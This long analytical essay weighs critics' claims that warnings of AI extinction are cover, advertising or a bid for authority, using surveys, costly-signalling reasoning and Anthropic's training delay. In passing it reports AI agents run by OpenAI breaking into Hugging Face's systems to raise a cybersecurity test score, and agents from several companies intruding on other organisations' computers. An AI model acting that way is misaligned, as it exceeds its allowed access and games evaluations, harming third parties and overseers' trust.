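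The OpenAI grant is a serious example, because the company did speed up the development that safety advocates feared. The other two are weaker, because neuroscientists have many reasons to map brains, including the study of disease, and Gleiberman doesn't show that the safety grant paid for any warehouse robots.

She also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof by arguing that, because nobody can prove superintelligence won't arrive within fifty years, we should plan as if it will. But in the 2003 sentence she quotes, Bostrom wrote only that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility and that it deserved serious attention. A homeowner can take the risk of fire seriously, and buy insurance, without planning as if the house will burn down.

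A writer in *Current Affairs* was also suspicious of Bostrom's caution. Bostrom says at the start of *Superintelligence* that many of its points are probably wrong, and he fills the book with words like "might" and "probably". The writer thought these qualifiers could protect him from criticism, and that readers forgot them once the nightmare scenario had frightened them. The qualifiers may have that effect, but an honest author who was unsure would use the same words. A better test is whether his recommendations become weaker where his evidence does. If he qualifies his forecasts heavily but demands drastic action without qualification, the qualifiers probably don't affect his reasoning.

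### Alarm as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in an essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". He was mainly complaining about journalists and academics who accept a company's boasts about its product and then denounce the consequences. Readers come away convinced that the product is powerful, as the company wanted.

In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, the blogger Doug Belshaw connects "criti-hype" with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. The ray is the idea that Meta can make people buy almost anything. A critic who warns that Meta controls our minds repeats this sales pitch and may lead investors to buy shares.

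Other people have since used the idea to criticize sellers who raise the alarm themselves. The introduction to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, lists technologies that supposedly could ruin us all and adds that this is what people tell you "when they're selling something". In this version, a company says its next model could threaten humanity, and investors and customers infer that such a powerful machine must also be very useful. The company gets money and publicity, and critics who repeat the warning advertise the product for free.

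Saying that a product might kill people can help sell it only if the danger implies that the product is capable. A warning that an AI might design a plague implies that it is very good at biology, whereas a warning that it makes up legal cases implies that it is bad at law. If companies are using alarm as advertising, they should therefore be more willing to talk about the first kind of danger than the second. Their warnings should be prominent, concern products they sell or plan to sell, and cluster around launches and funding rounds. The warnings should stop if they begin to drive customers away. People with nothing to sell should have less reason to give them.

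In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan describes how the financial side might work. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, points out that some estimates valued OpenAI at $500 billion and that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it, although AI companies had yet to show that they could reliably support themselves. If a company is building the last invention humanity will ever need, ordinary measures of a business may seem not to matter. He also thinks it convenient that so many people expect AGI in five to twenty years, soon enough to justify investment now but too far off to hold the forecasters to account.

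The promise in this argument probably matters more than the threat, because a company could claim to be building humanity's last invention without mentioning extinction. To show that the warnings themselves help sales, a critic would have to compare companies that warn about their products with similar companies that only boast about them.

In Amor Mundi (2015), Carrico described another commercial use for high stakes, writing that some champions of AI distracted people from the field's failures "simply by raising its pitch and stakes". If he was right, the talk should be most dramatic when the technology disappoints. That may fit some earlier periods, but it doesn't explain the warnings of the last few years well, because AI has improved very quickly in that time.

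Vinsel himself has continued to focus on critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that progressive scholars denounce technology's harms in public but choose to study the latest "emerging" technologies, which few people use and which aren't hurting anyone yet. If Vinsel is right, these scholars are helping technology companies, though presumably they don't want to.

### Guardians of humanity

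O'Sullivan's main subject is power. He argues that the leaders of AI companies have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians" by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of public debate. The argument he attributes to them has several steps:

1. Superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, and it could destroy us.
2. If responsible people don't build it first, reckless ones will.
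3. We are the responsible people.
4. The danger is too urgent and too technical for ordinary democratic debate.
5. Governments should therefore give us money, freedom and a leading part in writing the rules.

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, makes a similar case in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a survey of speculation about AI. Grba says that the leading companies often call for limits on who may do advanced AI research, arguing that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build AGI. Yet these firms work largely in secret, so outsiders can't check the controls. Grba adds that when engineers warn that their own products are unsafe, we should first doubt their professional ethics.

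If warnings are a bid for authority, we would expect them to present the speaker as the remedy. We would also expect companies to favour rules that they can meet and smaller rivals can't, and to oppose rules that would let outsiders stop them. O'Sullivan expects the warnings to produce "minimal regulation", while Grba describes companies that ask for licensing, which is a fairly strict form of regulation. A company could want both high barriers to entry and little supervision of established companies, but a critic has to say so, because otherwise any position a company takes on regulation will seem to confirm the charge.

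Some of O'Sullivan's examples fit his account badly. He complains that a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, placed its strongest obligations on developers of large, advanced models. They had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. But these developers included the companies whose leaders were giving the warnings, so the warnings brought them duties as well as influence.

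He also discusses November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company set aside its talk of saving humanity when it got in the way of profit. That is a reasonable reading, but it suggests the talk had little influence, since the people who prevailed had money and staff behind them and didn't need to mention extinction.

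O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies, public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, and a say for workers in how managers use algorithms. He also suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they release a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear superintelligence want these last two measures as well. MIRI goes further and wants a halt to frontier AI development that leads towards superintelligence. So O'Sullivan's objection can't apply to everyone who warns of extinction, and it would be better aimed at those who also claim to be the exception.

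Academics can also ask for a dangerous concentration of power. In his paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom described a system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings for signs that someone was preparing a catastrophe, and officers would respond. Grba writes that Bostrom discussed this without irony or self-criticism. That seems unfair, because Bostrom explained in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how such a system might be used. The Current Affairs writer quotes this footnote but reasonably objects that Bostrom listed the system's benefits in the text and left the drawbacks to the footnote. The scheme is alarming, but it would give power to governments, not to Bostrom or his institute.

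### Intention and effect

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says that AI could end civilisation, and the company's value rises. The executive may have said it to impress investors without believing it, which would be deliberate deception. Or the executive may believe it mainly because it makes the work feel important, which would be self-deception. Or the executive may believe it for good reasons, and investors may be impressed anyway.

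Most of the critics' arguments concern the effects of the warnings and do not require a deliberate strategy. Schulman says that cautious transhumanists "function as" a disinformation campaign, which describes the effect of their work rather than their aims. Grba says that the focus on AI risk serves the industry "intentionally or coincidentally". Gleiberman writes that investments in safety seem to accelerate harm "even if inadvertently", and that many effective altruists don't fully recognise what they are promoting. Her phrase "Trojan horse" suggests a plot, but much of her argument would hold even if nobody had planned anything.

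O'Sullivan makes the strongest accusation, that the "sleight of hand is neither accidental nor benign". But elsewhere in the essay he grants that the early theorists of superintelligence clarified real questions about control, and says the trouble is how easily others distort such ideas for political and commercial ends. Even a proposal for licences, which is plainly deliberate and in the proposing company's interest, doesn't prove bad faith, because an executive who sincerely thought rival companies reckless would probably propose the same thing.

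It is easier to prove that a warning benefits someone than to prove that it is a lie, but the proof also shows less. A motive makes someone's word less reliable if it would lead them to say the same thing whether or not it was true. Deception and self-deception can both have this effect, but a benefit that is only a side effect doesn't influence what the person says. If a seismologist warns of an earthquake and her book sells better as a result, her warning is as reliable as it was before. A critic who has shown only that warnings about AI happen to benefit the industry has given us a reason to watch the industry, but not to disbelieve the warnings.

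One important exception is that funders can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. O'Sullivan notes that philanthropists close to effective altruism have put a lot of money into AI safety, and that young researchers go where the money and prestige are. Imagine a field of 100 honest researchers, of whom 20 are very worried about extinction. If funders support all 20 of them and only 5 of the others, the public will mostly hear from a group in which 80% are very worried. All 25 are sincere, but only 20% of the field is very worried. Companies could produce the opposite bias by promoting researchers who aren't worried. In either case, it would help to survey the whole field instead of counting only the researchers with institutional backing and publicity.

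This kind of selection could also explain why warnings persist and spread, but not why people first gave them, when there was little money to attract anyone.

### Where the accounts conflict

The four accounts make different predictions, and some of them are hard to combine.

| What the warnings provide | Main audience | What the warnings should be like | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
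| Cover | Enthusiasts and their critics | Mild and reassuring | Warnings that persuade enthusiasts to give up a technology |
| Respectability | Academics and officials | Sober, hedged and academic | Warnings that people keep giving although they lose standing by it |
| Advertising | Investors and customers | Loud, and about the power of the speaker's own product | Warnings that continue although they drive customers away |
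| Authority | Governments and voters | Loud, with the speaker as the remedy | Demands for rules that would stop the speaker too |

The clearest conflict is between using warnings as cover and using them as advertising. To let people carry on with an easy conscience, a warning has to reassure them that someone is dealing with the problem, but to advertise, it has to make the danger vivid. A warning mild enough to calm an engineer will probably not excite an investor, and one frightening enough to excite the investor may lead the engineer to resign. Respectability also requires restraint, because someone who sounds too alarmed risks coming across as the crank that the academic style was supposed to hide.

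A company might get round this by telling different people different things. O'Sullivan says safety teams give AI companies "moral cover" and absorb criticism, while talk of humanity's last invention keeps investors interested. That is possible, and a critic could test it by comparing what a company tells its staff, its shareholders and the government.

Critics who don't say which audience they mean can make the charge fit any behaviour. They can call a hedged warning a bid for respectability and a frightening one an advertisement. They can dismiss a company's published safety research as cover, yet call the company reckless if it publishes none. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what a sincere warning would look like. The hardest case for all four accounts would be someone who gives a loud warning, has no product to sell, loses standing by speaking, and asks for a halt that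 would bind everyone, including the speaker.

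## Who gives the warnings, what they gain and what the warnings do

Alan Turing had no AI company to promote or transhumanist movement to defend. In a 1951 talk, he said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), gave a more precise warning in 1960. He wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. In a 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

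The fear that computers may take over didn't begin with people who hoped to upload their minds. These warnings came before the modern transhumanist movement, so nobody can have given them to make it respectable. The people who gave them weren't entirely disinterested, since a computing pioneer who says that computers may take over is also saying that computers matter. Good also thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, so he expressed both hope and fear in one paper, as Drexler and Bostrom did later.

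### Warnings from outside the movement

If a hope of salvation explains the warnings, people who don't share the hope should find them unconvincing. In 2015 *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, listed AI researchers who took the risk seriously, in response to journalists who wrote that only outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were worried. His best example was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Russell expected the control of AI to become as central to his field as containing the reaction is to fusion research. He also reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public took the issue very seriously in private.

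The list as a whole is weaker evidence, because Alexander also included people who expected superintelligence but didn't much fear it, such as Moravec, who welcomes robots as humanity's heirs. The list also includes the roboticist Andrew Davison, who had come to take the singularity seriously partly by reading Kurzweil, so his concern isn't independent of transhumanist writing.

The most prominent people to join since then are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and neither came to the subject through transhumanism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Hinton's is 10–20% and Bengio's is 20%, but LeCun's is below 0.01%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people mean extinction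 and others a permanent loss of power. Even so, Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are at least a thousand times LeCun's, so skill at building AI doesn't settle how dangerous it is. But Hinton and Bengio do show that someone can find the danger credible without any known interest in living for ever.

Some committed transhumanists dislike the warnings. In 2004 Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle, which lets governments restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. He wanted to put the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions, and to count the benefits that a ban would prevent.

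The sociologist Steve Fuller applied the same idea to Bostrom in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where Carrico had once been a fellow. Fuller found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. He preferred the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who looked for ways people might improve society while preparing for nuclear war. Fuller thought the death of a large part of humanity was much more likely than human extinction, and wrote that severe disruption offers a unique chance to pursue ideals that normal politics would block. He conceded that people who don't survive such a transition might not see it as a success.

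*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar quarrel at a panel in November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, who builds brain implants, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak is working on one of the technologies Bostrom promised in 1998, yet he argued against the caution that supposedly protects such projects.

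These disagreements count against the theory that transhumanists warn of catastrophe to help their movement. Gleiberman could reply that Bostrom still wanted the technologies in the end, and that a movement can benefit from a warning even if some of its members resent it. This reply may hold for Bostrom, but it can't apply to people who were never in the movement.

The old combination of promise and warning persists. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in the same essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. His reasons were partly personal, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and he himself survived an early cancer. Carrico would recognise this pattern.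 Amodei's personal stake is a reason to be careful with his dates for the cures, but the wish to cure disease would, if anything, tempt him to play down a danger that might delay them.

### What surveys of researchers find

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers, since a list of famous names doesn't show what the whole field believes. The most quoted result comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses, about 15% of the people it reached. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that one question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean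 is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer the survey, which would have skewed its results towards alarm. Nobody knows what the 85% who did not respond thought. This kind of selection can be strong. Before a public discussion of AI and extinction at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the question, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. A general survey about progress in AI presumably attracts a less worried group, but that group could still be unrepresentative.

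Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number. So we shouldn't treat the researchers' 5% as a measurement of the danger, though it is better evidence that many of them don't dismiss it.

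A larger survey seems at first to contradict even that. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports how more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not their main worry. According to Tech Brew (2025), the survey's organisers complained that a few powerful people, including company leaders and evangelists for the technology, were drowning out the range of views in the field.

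The two results are compatible. A parent asked what worries them most about a school might mention bullying, and would still want to know about a 5% chance that the roof will collapse. The UCL survey is good evidence for the critics' complaint that public debate exaggerates how much AI researchers think about extinction, but not that researchers consider the idea absurd.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to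 study them. We can't tell which from this survey because it took place at only one point in time.

The newest survey suggests that unease has spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. They could hold that view because they worry about unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't measure how many fear extinction.

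All these surveys matter to the credibility charge because individual researchers gain nothing by answering. Giving 5% in a survey doesn't attract investors or impress ministers. Some researchers may still overrate the power of their work out of professional pride, but they aren't performing for the public.

### Cheap and costly warnings

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an employer can learn from a job applicant's degree even if the applicant studied nothing useful. If able people find a degree easier to get, fewer of the others will think it worth the effort, so having one is evidence of ability. The general idea, called costly signalling, is that an action is good evidence of a hidden quality when imitating it wouldn't be worthwhile for people who lack the quality.

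Suppose half of the executives who might warn about AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. The invented figures below compare signing a statement with giving up something valuable, such as a lead over competitors.

| Action | Sincere executives who would do it | Insincere executives who would do it | Chance that someone who does it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement | 90% | 80% | 53% |
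| Gives up something valuable | 30% | 3% | 91% |

Signing is almost no evidence of sincerity, because an insincere executive gives up so little by doing it. Making the sacrifice is strong evidence, but most sincere executives don't make it either, so not making it lowers the chance that an executive is sincere only to 42%. A critic who proves that someone gave up little to give a warning has shown that the warning is poor evidence of sincerity, but hasn't shown that it was a lie.

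Many of the best-known warnings required little of the people who gave them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI for six months. Musk signed it, and in July he launched an AI company. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that didn't ask them to do anything. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

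In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could do so safely, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both this and the 2023 statement, while the three chief executives signed only the earlier one. We would expect this if the credibility charge were true of the companies, but also if the executives sincerely believed that a prohibition wouldn't work.

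In July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies issued their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that quickly followed, including regulatory capture (companies shaping the rules meant to restrain them) and virtue signalling. Some critics also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

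The last criticism overlooks the problem that the statement describes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to the two prisoners in a standard game theory puzzle. Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but it gains by carrying on whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone falls behind and makes little difference to the danger. Companies in this situation have a good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Insincere companies also have a good reason to ask for one if they expect the government to refuse. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A company risks less by requesting a slowdown the less likely it is to happen.

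Other warnings have come from people who gave up their jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports the researcher's complaint that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Resigning may be a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because people with these skills easily find other work and usually keep the shares they have already earned. Even so, it is hard to see the researcher's resignation as advertising for Anthropic.

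A colleague who stayed at the company estimated the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. People reasonably ask how anyone who believes this can go on working there. One answer appears in the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company reaches advanced AI first, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone makes the world more dangerous. The reasoning is valid, but staff at every company can use it, and they can't all be right that theirs is the careful one. It is also a sincere version of the argument that O'Sullivan attributes to AI executives, that responsible people must build the dangerous thing before reckless people do.

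People who ask for a halt avoid this difficulty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and called for an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence. In the Fortune article *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that governments should stop AI by controlling the chips it needs, which would end much of the work in his own field.

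Yudkowsky and Soares gain book sales and donations from their warnings, and Krueger has founded a campaigning organisation called Evitable. But anyone who mainly wanted money or influence in AI would do better to join the companies, which pay researchers very well to build the technology. The claim that the warnings are advertising fails for these three. They want governments to have authority over AI, but they aren't asking for a licence to build it themselves. A critic can still argue that they gain the heroic role of saving the world.

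A speaker's sacrifices for a warning show only that the speaker believes it. People have sold their homes because they expected the world to end on a particular date, and it did not end. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Even if we are convinced that Christiano means it, we still need to know his reasons.

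### Anthropic's delayed training run

The best test of a company's sincerity so far came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

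The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models for the first 14 days after training. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept it up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day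 wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate isn't independent support, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, whereas Amodei had hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

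A six-week delay could show that a company takes the danger seriously even if it barely changed when superintelligence arrived and did little to reduce the danger, because the company could lose customers to a competitor in that time. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic really gave up six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway, which would make the pause "safety-washing". Another answered that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it. An outside evaluator with access to the company's plans could settle this, and Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators.

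Anthropic also gains from its reputation for caution, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Many recruits have joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. So the critics are right that safety brings the company staff and customers. In Amodei's account, though, that is how good practices spread, and a practice that other companies copy can reduce the danger whatever anyone's motives were.

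The timing of the essays is ambiguous. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the first appeared about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading and the second less than two weeks after. A suspicious reader will think they were written with investors in mind, but people also had a reason for alarm. In the summer before the first essay, AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman had until then been a leading advocate of speed, but according to Axios he said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that the industry might have to pace development.

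Amodei's proposals for legislation only partly fit the theory that companies warn in order to gain authority. He presents Anthropic as an example of responsible development and rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". But he also wants the government to be able to block a company's training runs as well as its releases, and states to be free to pass stricter laws than Washington. A waiting period for the most capable new models would bind the leading companies first, including Anthropic. An executive who only wanted to keep out small competitors would have asked for different rules.

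Reactions to the delay count against Schulman's theory that cautious writers provide cover for enthusiasts. If he were right, people who worry about AI would have cited the delay as proof that someone was dealing with the risk. Lifland welcomed it as a step in the right direction but wanted a pause as soon as possible and an agreement with China. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was much harsher. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After seeing the details, Häggström (2026) raised the proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

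Companies that admit to danger may also attract investigators. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. A company that talked about danger only to look powerful would hardly welcome such an inquiry. But we can't attribute the whole inquiry to the warnings, because the incidents alone might have prompted it.

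### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Even a sincere and well-founded warning could do damage if it drew attention away from people AI is already harming. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by then.

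Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned some participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

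Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the average difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

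| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

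Frightening headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously. In most comparisons the headlines didn't reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It deserves some weight, but there was no such fall in the third experiment. The third was also larger, and each participant in it rated all the kinds of harm, whereas participants in the second rated one statement for each kind.

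The experiments are more limited than the paper's title suggests. Reading five headlines once is very different from reading them every week for three years. Ratings also don't force people to choose between problems. Someone can give both a broken leg and a house fire nine out of ten without deciding which to spend the next hour on.

Critics therefore reply that the displacement happens in institutions, where money and time are scarce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

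Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) try to show how this happens in politics, in a critical review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament in 2023. The next year, Bengio became chair of a group working on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center helped draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes.

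These examples show that the warnings have influenced politicians, but not that they have displaced other concerns. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and in the same month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes. The European Union's AI Act, which became law that summer, bans social scoring, regulates AI in hiring and policing, and places duties on the makers of the most powerful models. Legislators in both places dealt with both kinds of harm. Bareis and colleagues also say that allies of Vice President JD Vance, including the investor Marc Andreessen, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to accept, since Andreessen has ridiculed such fears and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

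According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee added that it couldn't rule out catastrophe.

Displacement would be easiest to measure in funding, but the critics have mostly argued from examples. It would help to know where the money would otherwise have gone. If a donor who fears extinction gives AI safety $10 million that would otherwise have gone to pandemic research, research on biased algorithms has lost nothing. But if a government agency moves ten investigators from discrimination cases to tests for dangerous capabilities, the discrimination cases lose those investigators. Gleiberman's figures for Open Philanthropy's grants show where the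 foundation's money went, but not what it would otherwise have funded.

Bareis and colleagues also borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present. The phrase connects the two halves of the critique, because anyone who fears a superintelligence has already assumed that somebody can build one. The phrase was more persuasive before 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that by October of that year, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' computers. A company that has to repair its systems after such a break-in is suffering a present harm, which people who worry about loss of control had been describing for years.

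The warnings have had some effect on the American government. Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence now recommends outside evaluators much like those his company has accepted. But the administration has rejected calls to slow down, even though in the five polls Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump explained that "whoever wins AI, wins". If his officials are neglecting biased hiring software, competition with China is a more likely reason than a preoccupation with human extinction.

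## Robot uprisings and clone armies: the caricature and the arguments

"Robot uprisings and clone armies" is shorthand for everything that sounds silly in futurists' warnings, not a phrase from any particular critic. Journalists have often put "robot uprising" in headlines about real AI research. Clone armies come from science fiction, and many of the serious warnings about human cloning came from official committees and opponents of transhumanism. Neither image describes well what Bostrom and Yudkowsky have feared.

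### Where the two images come from

Stories about robot rebellion are as old as the word "robot". Karel Čapek introduced the word in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers revolt against their makers. Later writers made the robots weapons instead of workers. In Philip K. Dick's 1953 story "Second Variety", the United Nations sends killer machines against the Soviet Union, and the machines end up attacking both sides.

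Journalists used this familiar plot when research on the subject began to attract attention. In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the University of Cambridge said would study "extinction-level" risks from technologies such as biotechnology and AI. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* illustrated the news with a picture of the Terminator. But Price, quoted in the same story, was worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

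Price also said that he and his colleagues wanted to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community". Supporters of the credibility charge could fairly quote this, but anyone who founds a centre for a neglected subject wants respectable scientists to take it up, whether or not the subject deserves it.

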